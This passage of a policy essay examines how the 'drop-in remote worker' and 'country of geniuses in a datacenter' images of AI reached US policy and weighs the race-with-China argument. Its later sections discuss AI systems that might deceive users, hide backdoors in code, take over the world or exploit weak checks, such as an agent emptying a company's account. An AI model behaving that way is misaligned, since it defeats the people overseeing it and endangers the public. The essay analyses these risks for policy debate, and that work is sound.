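The order also affects how soon the rest might follow. AI research contains both kinds of work. Making a training program run faster has a measurable result, and AI already speeds it up a great deal. Deciding which experiment is worth running has no such measure, and METR's staff found nothing they could use for that work. If better code and faster experiments are enough to teach models that kind of judgment, Aschenbrenner's date could still be about right. Otherwise, companies may have AI that is brilliant at specialized work for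 some years before they have AI they can depend on as they would a new colleague.

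## How policymakers took up the two images

Policymakers in Washington encountered both images well before AI came close to matching either description. It is harder to establish how much the images affected policy. Officials may repeat a phrase because it is vivid, without accepting the claim behind it that huge numbers of expert AI workers will soon exist. Even a government that accepts the claim may do nothing about it. The best evidence of influence would be a policy that officials wouldn't otherwise have adopted, but such a policy is hard to find for either image.

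### A viral essay and a congressional commission

The self-published essay *Situational Awareness* went viral (Fortune, 2025). Ivanka Trump recommended it on X in September 2024, six weeks before her father won the presidential election, but she held no office, and her post doesn't show that anyone on his campaign read the essay. There is better evidence that policymakers read *AI 2027*, since Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it.

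People who think Aschenbrenner influenced policy usually point to a November 2024 recommendation by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which studies the security effects of trade with China and gives Congress non-binding advice. USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) makes 32 recommendations, the first of which is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report.

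The programme would work mainly through contracts. The commission wanted Congress to authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give the necessary supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in a system that makes suppliers fill defence orders before other orders. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the Apollo programme and the original Manhattan Project had also used contracts with industry. Kuiken's version would leave the companies more independent than Aschenbrenner expected.

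The commission defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, but adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only equalled people would meet the first part of this definition but not the second, so Congress would have had trouble telling when the programme had succeeded. The second part is also stricter than Amodei's definition of powerful AI, which requires superiority only in most relevant fields.

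The case for urgency was also weak. Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, said that "China is racing towards AGI", as Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters. But none of the key findings in USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter behind the recommendation, mentions AGI. According to those findings, the United States leads in AI models and total computing power, and the United States and like-minded countries lead in advanced chips. The chapter does describe a 2017 Chinese government plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, along with very large subsidies for chipmaking, but a country could do all of that for ordinary industrial and military reasons.

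Kuiken gave Axios a different argument. He had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China might surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies for a warning. That is a sensible reason to watch China closely, but if it justified a crash programme, it would justify one for any technology in which a rival might secretly be ahead.

The essay seems to have influenced the recommendation. Aschenbrenner predicted a government AGI project, and compared it to the building of the atomic bomb, four months before the commission finished its text. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which discusses how to protect such a project from sabotage and spying, connects the two, with links to the essay, Ivanka Trump's post and the commission's report on a single page.

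But the recommendation cites no source, and the chapter's notes on Chinese technology policy, AI chips and computing power don't cite *Situational Awareness*. The commission had held a hearing on AI and other emerging technologies in February 2024, before Aschenbrenner published his essay. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, published a similar security agenda in May, also before the essay. Amodei's essay can't have influenced the recommendation, because the commission's text is current only to October 11, the day his essay appeared.

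The recommendation also leaves out much of what distinguished Aschenbrenner's argument. It includes no call for the laboratories to defend themselves against spies, which was his most urgent demand, and no work on controlling the AI once it is built. The essay probably made a government AGI programme easier to propose, but a commission whose job is to compare the United States with China could have arrived at the idea without it.

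Axios asked Kuiken about the danger that people could lose control of AGI. He answered that he would rather the US government had the capability than the Chinese government. He added that there were "definitely risks along the way" and that people would have to discuss them. The first part of his answer addressed which government would own the AI but not whether any owner could control it.

The government has not since taken over the AI laboratories. Private companies still develop the leading models, and Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. An executive order of November 2025 came closest to the commission's language. It launched the Genesis Mission and described it as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Under the mission, the Department of Energy combines the national laboratories' data and supercomputers so that AI can speed up research. That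 purpose is closer to Amodei's hopes for science than to a race for AGI.

The commission has since turned to other worries. The USCC working paper *Two Loops* (March 2026) repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but is mainly about factories. It argues that China can use open AI models throughout its manufacturing industry and collect valuable data from them, even if export controls keep it from buying the best chips. China could gain that advantage without reaching AGI first.

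### How Anthropic used the country of geniuses

Amodei's phrase reached governments more directly, because his own company presented it to them. In February 2025, Anthropic published his statement on the Paris AI Action Summit, an international meeting of governments and AI companies. In March, Anthropic (2025) responded to a White House request for ideas for a national AI plan. Amodei discussed that submission the same month at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, which published the transcript as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*.

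| Occasion | Description of the "country" | Main requests | On the AI's own aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris statement | "an entirely new state populated by highly intelligent people" | Keep democracies in the lead; enforce transparency and measure security risks; track effects on jobs | Models can deceive users and pursue unintended goals |
| White House submission | "a concentration of intellectual capability" | Testing, export controls, laboratory security, electricity, government use of AI, economic data | One study on controlling "highly agentic models" |
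| CFR talk | "a country of genius remote workers" | Much the same, plus faster approval of new medicines | "what is their intent?" |

In his Paris statement, Amodei compared the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" to a new state on the world stage, and gave this as a reason for democracies to keep their lead, for example by controlling the supply of chips. He also wrote that it "could represent the largest change to the global labor market in human history". He warned that, without very careful training, models can pursue goals their developers never intended. He wanted governments to enforce transparency about the safety plans that companies had already promised to follow, and he called the summit a missed opportunity.

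A month after telling an international summit that AI systems can deceive their users, the company said much less about that danger in its White House submission. Its tests were for what a model could help someone do, especially with biological weapons and cyberattacks. It came closest to misalignment in the last item of a list about laboratory security, a surprisingly small request to study the measures that might become necessary to keep "sufficient control over" highly agentic models.

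The submission also shortened Amodei's definition from six properties to four, leaving out the millions of copies, their speed and their ability to cooperate. These are what make the AI a country, and without them one very capable system running on its own would count as a country of geniuses. A White House official who read only the submission would not have learned that the phrase referred to millions of copies.

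Anthropic expressed varying degrees of certainty. It wrote in the submission that powerful AI "could emerge" within about two years, but in the public summary it wrote that it "will emerge". Amodei told the CFR audience that he was perhaps 70 or 80 per cent confident in his forecast, and that people might spend the next ten years laughing at him.

In the talk, he also joined the two images, describing the country as one of "genius remote workers" who could do anything a person does on a computer. In reply to a question about existential risk, he asked the audience to imagine ten million geniuses suddenly appearing in Antarctica. People would want to know whether an existing country owned them, whether individuals could misuse them, and what the geniuses themselves intended. Earlier he had said that it isn't safe to assume AI systems will do exactly what their designers or users want, because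 developers grow them more than build them.

The image of a country can lead people to ask about the AI's aims, and Amodei thought it would be strange not to. When an interviewer asked what the government should do, he proposed export controls, tests for national-security risks, help against industrial espionage, quicker approval of medicines, more electricity and preparation for economic disruption. None of these six proposals was to find out what the AI's aims are. He saw some room for a narrow agreement with China on misaligned AI, but thought serious cooperation would probably need strong evidence that the danger was imminent.

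### What the government adopted and what it left out

Officials at the Paris summit were already thinking more about competition than about safety. Vance said there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety*, Scott (2025) concluded that competition had become "the North Star" for lawmakers around the world. Anthropic's argument about keeping ahead of China fit these priorities much better than its warning about deceptive models.

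The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July, called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy" so early in its development. It still proposed research on interpreting and controlling AI systems. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the plan's proposals on infrastructure, government use of AI, safety testing and security coordination, and said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's submission.

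Similar recommendations don't prove that Anthropic persuaded anyone, because the White House received more than 10,000 responses to its request for ideas, and nearly every large AI company wanted more electricity and more government customers. The recommendations that fewer companies shared are a better test of Anthropic's influence. After the plan came out, Anthropic still regarded strict export controls and transparency standards as work to be done.

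Any influence on export controls was unsteady. Anthropic had asked the government to restrict the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The administration did so in April 2025 but reversed the decision in July. It also scrapped a Biden-era rule, which Amodei had supported, limiting chip sales to many other countries. More recently, it has tightened other export controls. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, November 2026) describes a new licence requirement for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

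In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds a similar gap between Aschenbrenner's forecasts and events. Dubach considers Aschenbrenner's predictions about computing and energy more convincing than those about politics, and notes that commercial deals and looser export controls were not the security response Aschenbrenner had expected. Aschenbrenner had assumed that officials who understood how powerful AI would become would treat it as a weapon, but in 2025 many of them treated it as a product to sell abroad.

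Amodei tried again in January 2026 with *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he wrote that opportunity rather than risk was now driving many political decisions about AI. He invited readers to see the country of geniuses as a national security adviser would, and the first worry he listed was what the geniuses wanted. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he wrote the essay to jar people and start a public debate.

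Amodei's image lost some of its meaning as it reached the public. *'Country of geniuses in a data center'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) stated in its headline that every AI cluster would have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. This turned Amodei's thought experiment about a single country into a forecast about every large group of AI computers in the world.

In September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

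The name of the Accord is not much of a victory for Aschenbrenner, who made superintelligence the centre of his argument. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, and that an executive order told federal agencies to do the same without changing the legal definition. An official following the order could apply the term even to a spam filter. The government has adopted the word without committing itself to the claim that AI will vastly outperform people.

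The promised safety teams and auditors matter more than the name. An auditor could check whether a company monitors its AI systems and can stop them. Neither the commission's recommendation nor the main proposals in Anthropic's submission would have required this. Companies and officials have yet to settle the standards that will determine how thorough the checks are. The commitments are also voluntary, whereas Anthropic had asked in Paris for governments to enforce transparency. The Accord is weak evidence for the influence of either essay, because by September 2026 officials could react to what AI was doing and no longer needed an image to help them imagine it.

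### Whether metaphors change views on policy

In *AI is Like…* (2023), Matthijs Maas, who studies AI law and policy, lists 55 analogies for AI and argues that they can affect policy at several stages, from setting the agenda to deciding how judges apply old laws to new technology. His point applies to the worker and the country. If AI is a new kind of worker, it seems to be a matter for officials who deal with employment, training and tax, whereas a new foreign state would concern diplomats and generals.

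Experiments have produced mixed evidence on how strongly such comparisons affect people. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people one of two short reports about crime in an imaginary city. Both reports had the same statistics, but one called crime a beast and the other called it a virus. Readers of the beast version were nearly 20 percentage points more likely to propose tougher enforcement rather than social reform. Hardly any of them thought the metaphor had influenced their answer.

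Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers repeated the test in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014). They added a version with no metaphor and found that the choice of metaphor made no difference. An older review of many experiments, *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (2002) by Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard, found that metaphors were slightly more persuasive than literal language, with an average correlation of 0.07. This means that metaphor accounted for about half of one per cent of the variation in people's attitudes (0.07 squared).

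None of this research was about AI, and the participants usually spent only a few minutes on a subject they had no stake in. Someone who has worked on China policy for years has firmer opinions and is probably harder to sway with a phrase. But the experiments only measure how people answer a question a researcher has put to them, and the essays may have had more effect on which questions got onto a committee's agenda.

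Anthropic's documents also suggest that the image can support many different policies. The company used the country of geniuses to argue for tighter chip controls and for new questions in the Census Bureau's surveys. A reader who thought of the geniuses as immigrants might propose deciding how many to admit each year. People learn from the metaphor to expect a large change, but the policies they favor seem to depend largely on their existing concerns.

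### Who gains if officials believe it

Critics say AI insiders tell governments that AI will soon be enormously powerful because the insiders make money from it. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to win regulations that would favour it over smaller companies. At CFR, the interviewer asked Amodei to answer a cynic who would call the company's talk of its mission "all marketing". Amodei cited decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including delaying the release of the first Claude by about six months. He later conceded that the public might be right about AI and that he might be "high on [his] own supply".

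Aschenbrenner's financial interest is easier to see, because his hedge fund invests based on his forecasts. It is normal for an investor to publish a forecast and then bet on it, and doing so at least shows that he believed what he wrote. But a government race to AGI would also have raised demand for the chips and electricity that such a fund invests in.

Commission members could have interests too. Martina and Tong noted that Helberg advised the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells AI systems to the US military. The programme he voted for would have sent public money to leading AI companies.

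Some of the requests in Anthropic's submission would benefit the company even if the forecast were wrong. Anthropic asked federal agencies to find every instance in which employees process text, images, audio or video, and to add AI to that work. It would profit from this even if models never improved again. In the same document, Anthropic told the White House that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was, on many benchmarks, the most capable system on the market. It also wanted 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, which by Amodei's account was about as much as the whole US grid had added in 2024. Cheaper electricity would help any company that rents data centres.

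Mandatory testing is a harder case. It would cost Anthropic money and could delay its products, so asking for it looks like evidence of sincerity. Sacks would reply that the tests favor large companies because start-ups can't afford them. Which effect is bigger depends on details such as whether the rules exempt small developers. Export controls are similar, since they hold back Chinese competitors like DeepSeek but anger Nvidia, which makes many of the chips Anthropic uses.

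Commercial interest may better explain which parts of the images reached policy than why the authors believed them. Contracts, electricity and federal customers help the whole industry, so officials heard about them from many companies. Few companies had a similar reason to lobby for research into what goals AI systems might have. Anthropic is a partial exception, because it sells Claude as a safer product and gains customers when people worry about misaligned AI. But its advice to the White House included only one line on the subject.

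## The national-security argument, premise by premise

Aschenbrenner and Amodei also gave governments a reason to care about AI that doesn't depend on any company's profits. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A datacenter will soon hold expert labour on the scale of a nation.
2. Whoever controls that labour will have a decisive military and economic advantage.
3. A rival state could build it or steal it first.
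4. So the state must secure the work against theft and keep a lead.

The conclusion needs one more assumption, which is that the state that gets there first will be able to control what it has built.

### Aschenbrenner's government project

Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers inventing weapons, and expects them to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead matters. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. A coalition with stealth aircraft, guided bombs and better sensors beat it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. He puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. In his view, it might even let a country strike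 first and disable a rival's nuclear arsenal by finding its submarines, sabotaging its missiles with tiny drones and shooting down any that were still launched.

He thinks China can compete by building more than the United States and stealing what it lacks. In 2024 he thought Chinese factories could already make good enough chips, at two to three times Nvidia's cost for the same performance. He expected the largest clusters to run short of electricity before chips, and China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. American laboratories led in algorithms, but he thought spies could easily steal those, since someone who knew the main ideas could explain them in an hour's call. He thought China could also copy a finished automated researcher and use it to start its own intelligence explosion, a period of rapid progress in which AI systems do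 the research that improves AI.

Aschenbrenner therefore predicts a government effort he calls "The Project". In 2026 or 2027 frightened officials would ask whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI, and by 2027 or 2028 a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The companies might stay nominally private, dealing with the Pentagon much as Boeing does, but they would merge their work and the government would be in charge. He presents this mainly as a forecast, but he also argues for it, because he thinks no company can keep out Chinese intelligence on its own and no chief executive should command something comparable to a nuclear arsenal. No such project existed in December 2026, but his dates still leave time for one.

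He also wants a lead for safety. He expects moments in an intelligence explosion when developers no longer understand what their systems are doing and ought to stop, perhaps for six months, to check them. A country with a two-year lead could do this and still be ahead, but one with a two-month lead would probably carry on and hope its systems were safe.

He calls an international treaty on safety "fanciful". The nuclear agreements of the 1980s left each side with thousands of warheads, so cheating by building a few more would have gained little. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a secret crash programme could decide the outcome. He would offer China a deal only once an American victory was clear. Under that deal, China would give up its own superintelligence in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee that nobody would interfere in its affairs.

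### Amodei's entente and the security adviser

In 2024 Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would develop AI quickly, secure its supply of chips, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's other benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, those outside would eventually do better by accepting the same offer than by competing. He compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. At best, he writes, the strategy could bring an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently as dominant as they were at the end of the Cold War.

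His January 2026 essay approaches the subject from the other side. Amodei asks what a national security adviser should make of his imagined country of 50 million geniuses if it suddenly appeared somewhere in the world. The adviser should ask five questions:

1. What does this country want, and could it dominate the world through weapons, hacking, influence or manufacturing?
2. If it simply follows instructions, like a country of mercenaries, could terrorists use some of its people to cause far more destruction than they could alone?
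3. If a dictator or a rogue company built it and controls it, could that owner seize power over everyone else?
4. If it only trades peacefully, could it still cause mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of wealth?
5. Could the changes it brings destabilise the world because they come so quickly?

The argument about rival states mainly concerns who owns the country. The adviser would have to worry about the other four questions even if China had no AI industry.

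Amodei wants democracies to stop selling China chips, chipmaking tools and datacenters, which he calls perhaps the most important single action they can take. He thinks this would hold autocracies back for a few years and give democracies time they could use to build AI more carefully. Aschenbrenner expects the government to take over AI development, but Amodei doesn't ask for that. He would restrain AI companies through law and industry standards, and he lists them among the organisations that might misuse AI to gain power. He would also forbid democracies to use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home.

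### Whether expert labour is a decisive weapon

Developers can already run enough copies of a model to satisfy the first premise. But AI has shown genius mainly in mathematics, and building a new weapon also requires engineers who can deal with materials, suppliers and failed tests.

The claim of decisive advantage is much harder to establish, and the existence of drop-in remote workers wouldn't be enough to support it. Aschenbrenner consistently attributes the advantage to superintelligence. In his chapter on the government project, one development that would alarm Washington is that drop-in remote workers begin to automate software engineering and other office jobs. Getting from these workers to dominance takes two more steps. Automated researchers would have to produce superintelligence quickly, and superintelligence would have to produce usable weapons quickly. If either step is slow,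 the leading country has a large supply of cheap office labour. That would make it richer and would help in a long war, but its rivals could soon have similar workers.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state might benefit from AGI by spreading it through its economy, even if it wasn't the first to develop it. They think superintelligence could give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it improved military power very suddenly and defeated nuclear deterrence. If the improvement were gradual, other states could build their own systems and keep up, or interfere before the leader had won.

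Amodei's geniuses are better than ordinary remote workers but may fall well short of superintelligence, and his own list of limits gives reasons to doubt that they would be decisive. Suppose a new missile defence needs five years of building and testing, however fast AI designs it. A rival whose AI is two years behind then finishes two years later. The leader alone has the defence for those two years, which is dangerous, but it would have to start or threaten a war in that time to make its advantage last.

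Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow progress, but argues that robots would soon do the building too. He adds that the first superintelligent systems might disable a rival's forces by hacking before anyone had built a new weapon. Hacking is his strongest example, because it needs no factories and AI is already very good at programming. Still, an attacker would have to be confident of stopping nearly every nuclear missile on the first attempt, and couldn't rehearse on the real systems without risking discovery.

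The Gulf War is weaker evidence than it looks. The coalition had spent decades manufacturing its equipment and training people to use it, so it had much more than a lead in knowledge. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. The United States had far better technology than its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan too, and lost both wars because the other side was willing to fight longer.

Amodei sounds more certain in 2026 than he did in 2024, comparing a war against a country of geniuses to one between humans and mice. But he says only that he is "not totally sure" nuclear weapons would still deter an attack, and that the stakes are too high to take the chance. This argument from caution supports measures that are fairly cheap and safe, such as refusing to sell chips. It is a poor reason to develop AI as fast as possible, because that could also end in catastrophe.

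Some sceptics reject this whole way of thinking. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, compares talk about AGI to religious prophecy of the end times. It identifies an assumption behind the race, that AGI could solve every other scientific problem, which would make building it the only problem that matters. If AGI could solve fewer of those problems, it would matter less which country built it first. The comparison to prophecy doesn't show that the forecasts are wrong, though, and some of what the paper mocks has begun to happen.

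### How far behind China is

Recent evidence on China's computing power supports Amodei more than Aschenbrenner. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI datacenters, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, as Aschenbrenner predicted, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. Amodei's claim in January that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity still looks right.

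The gap between the models is much smaller. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) used benchmark scores to compare the best models that anyone can download with the best ones that companies only sell access to. The leading downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American one was about six months behind. Any government can run these downloadable models without stealing them.

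Three months probably understates the American lead, because the leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released, and benchmarks can miss weaknesses that appear in real work. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) found a longer gap in cyber, which may be the skill that matters most to an intelligence agency. This evidence suggests that China is more likely to get there soon after the United States than to get there first. Arriving second would be a disaster for China only if a few months were decisive.

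Such a short gap is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's safety plan. A country that is three months ahead and pauses for six months will restart three months behind. With a seven-month lead, it would restart one month ahead. Both starting leads are much closer to the two-month lead he feared than to the two years he hoped for.

Computing power could restore part of the lead. If China had an equally good model but could run only 7% as many copies, it would have 3.5 million geniuses to America's 50 million. The 7% comes from comparing two sites, not two countries, so the real ratio could be quite different. But a country with many more chips could also run many more experiments, and might extend its lead once AI did most of the research. This is a reason to guard chips, as Amodei proposes. Guarding algorithms looks less promising, since Chinese developers have already come within months of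 the best public models, whether by discovery, copying or theft.

Even a two-year lead over China would also be useless for safety if American companies are racing one another. A laboratory that stopped for six months would lose its customers to domestic competitors long before it had to worry about China. This is one of Aschenbrenner's reasons for wanting to merge the laboratories. Amodei would rely on a common legal framework. The United States has neither, and the voluntary commitments that companies made in September 2026 provide for safety teams and auditors but not for a shared pause.

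### Tegmark's suicide race

The physicist Max Tegmark attacked the entente strategy in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), within a week of the strategy's publication. He argues that if democracies rushed to develop AGI, China would too, and both would neglect safety in order to win. He calls this a "suicide race", which both sides lose if either finishes, because people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He points out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree that smarter-than-human AI could take over, and differ from him only in expecting to keep control.

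Tegmark wants governments to encourage "tool AI", which he defines as AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals. Governments would set safety standards for it, as they do for medicines and aircraft. Developers would not be allowed to sell AGI until they could show quantitatively that it was safe, just as jet engine makers must demonstrate a tiny failure rate.

Tegmark doesn't think this has to begin with a treaty. In a reply to readers, he argued that neither the American government nor the Chinese Communist Party would want a domestic company to build something that could overthrow it. Each would therefore stop its own companies out of self-interest, and would then have a reason to help stop everyone else's. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium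 on superintelligence.

This works only if both governments believe they would probably lose control of AGI. A government that puts the chance at one in a hundred, and expects its rival to take that risk, has a selfish reason to build AGI first. As an early commenter on Tegmark's essay pointed out, the two sides mainly disagree about whether losing control is likelier or worse than permanent authoritarian rule. Tegmark thinks it highly unlikely that anyone will solve the control problem in time. Amodei thinks the odds are good if people act carefully, and he fears a Chinese dictatorship that nobody could ever remove.

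Tegmark's category of tool AI is also hard to apply to the drop-in remote worker. Employers would want such a worker because it can finish a long project without direction, but it would still count as a tool if people could reliably control it. Regulators would have to decide whether people could reliably control it, and companies and safety researchers already disagree about that.

### The Manhattan trap

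Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that racing to build it would be reckless if both were true.

The first danger they describe is war. If an American project were about to make China's nuclear weapons useless, China would have a strong reason to attack it before it finished, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike on datacenters. They see three ways to avoid this, and a problem with each. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States wouldn't need to race either. The United States might keep the project secret, but its use of electricity and chips would be hard to hide. Or China might think it could still win, but then it would have to be so close behind that the United States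 had no time to spare for safety. Better protection against spies could even increase the danger, because China would have more reason to attack the project if it couldn't steal the technology.

This counts heavily against a two-year lead as a route to safety. Aschenbrenner warns that each side would be tempted to disable the other's clusters before it was too late, but he also expects China to accept a deal once it sees that it can't win. China might instead see that moment as its last chance to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would also make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, where most of the best AI chips come from. Aschenbrenner himself compares Taiwan to Berlin in 1960 if most of the world's uranium had been under the city.

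The same assumptions make loss of control more likely and more damaging. The leader's advantage is decisive only if AI improves too fast for rivals to respond, and safety researchers would have just as little time. A system that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign states. Aschenbrenner trusts the constitution, the courts and generals who refuse illegal orders to prevent this. Yet he also warns that a dictator's robot police would be perfectly obedient, and a democracy's would be too unless someone designed them to refuse illegal orders.

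Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but in a trust dilemma each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate this with the following payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10 each | State 0, rival 2 |
| **State races** | State 2, rival 0 | 1 each |

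If p is the probability that the rival holds back, a state can expect 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. The threshold is this low because a state gains only 2 by racing alone. If it gained 9, it would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back. If it gained more than 10, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the two countries would be in a prisoner's dilemma. People who expect to control superintelligence will put the gain from racing alone high, and Tegmark would put it at or below zero.

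Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational. The United States thinks that it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that China has a 20% chance of building it if the United States doesn't. If the US government considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as an uncontrolled one, it will build. An agreement that reduced China's chance from 20% to 5% would reverse the decision. Inspectors could miss some violations, as long as the chance of China building superintelligence by cheating stayed below 10%.

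Inspectors may not be able to do even that. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and largely separate from the ordinary economy. The two images suggest the opposite. If millions of AI workers do a country's accounts and write its software, a government could switch the same chips to secret research overnight, and an inspector counting chips wouldn't notice. Inspectors would have to monitor what the chips were doing, and both companies and armies would resist that.

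### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, proposed a different solution in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect states to sabotage any rival that bids for AI dominance, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on datacenters. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think the threat of sabotage could deter states from trying. They still want the United States to compete with China in chips and in military uses of AI, and to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

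Their proposal relies on the danger that Katzke and Futerman want to avoid. Nuclear deterrence works partly because a missile launch is easy to recognize and the response is horrifying. A training run that is about to produce superintelligence may look like any other, so a government that waits to be certain may act too late. The plan also works best if the geniuses are all in one datacenter. If the copies run in dozens of rented buildings in several countries, a saboteur would have to attack many targets, some belonging to neutral states. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the plan would need changes to meet the conditions for deterrence.

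### Whose country it is

A security official who hears about a powerful new country will think of the usual responses, such as spying on it, deterring it, denying it technology and forming alliances against it. These may all help against China, but they don't help an American company whose own AI has stopped following instructions. People can easily mistake the geniuses in an American datacenter for Americans who will take their country's side. The entente strategy encourages this mistake, because in Amodei's account of it, democracies use AI to defeat their enemies with no check on whether the AI is willing.

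The 2026 thought experiment is better in this respect, because the country of geniuses appears from nowhere and the adviser can't assume that it is friendly. Amodei's first question is about its intentions, and the adviser has to ask it about a datacenter in Tennessee as well as one in Inner Mongolia. The adviser can't answer it with export controls, guards or a government takeover of the laboratories. A lead gives a nation more time to look for an answer, but if nobody uses the time for that, the leading nation will only be the first to discover what its AI intends.

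## Whether AI workers would share their employers' aims

Both images describe an AI's abilities. A hostile system that needed to keep its position would do the work just as well as a loyal one, so neither image helps a security adviser or an employer find out what an AI intends.

The missing information is how an AI worker is disposed to act, which we can ask about without settling whether a language model has feelings. If an agent would empty the company's bank account whenever checks were unlikely, the company has the same problem whether or not the agent "wants" the money.

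### Three treatments of alignment

Aschenbrenner calls himself a strong optimist about alignment. He worries less about misaligned superintelligence than about new weapons, destructive wars and permanent dictatorships. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model using people's ratings of its behaviour. He expects successors to this method to "mostly work fine" for AI workers at about human level, because people can still tell good behaviour from bad at that level.

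Aschenbrenner expects training based on human ratings to fail once AI systems become superhuman. If such a system wrote a million lines of code in a programming language it had invented, a human rater couldn't tell whether the code contained a backdoor, so training couldn't penalise it. In an intelligence explosion, developers might go from systems they can supervise to systems they can't in less than a year. Over the same months, failures would become far more dangerous, and the systems might stop reasoning in English, which at present lets people read some of their plans. Aschenbrenner proposes aligning systems slightly smarter than people and having them do the research needed to align their successors. He acknowledges that developers would then be relying on research by systems whose honesty they hadn't yet established.

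On this account the drop-in remote worker is fairly safe, and the danger comes from its successors. But Aschenbrenner also writes that aligning human-level systems won't be enough even at the start, because the first AI that can do all of an AI researcher's job will already be far better than people at parts of it. The state of AI in 2026 supports this view, since current systems are far better at mathematics than at ordinary office work. A company that uses such a system as a junior analyst can supervise only some of its work. Aschenbrenner thinks present methods are good enough to align a purely human-level worker, but such a worker may never exist.

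Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* describes what might happen "if everything goes right", so it assumes that alignment succeeds. This is a reasonable assumption for an essay about benefits, but people who quote "country of geniuses in a datacenter" usually leave it out, because nothing in the phrase refers to it.

By January 2026 Amodei had made alignment the central question. He thinks the country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. The geniuses would lack bodies, but they could control existing robots, design better ones or pay people to act for them. The danger therefore depends on how likely AI systems are to behave this way, and in what conditions. Amodei rejects both the view that they never would and the view that they inevitably would. Unlike Aschenbrenner, he worries about the geniuses themselves, not only about a superintelligence they might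 build.

### How a model learns to work for weeks

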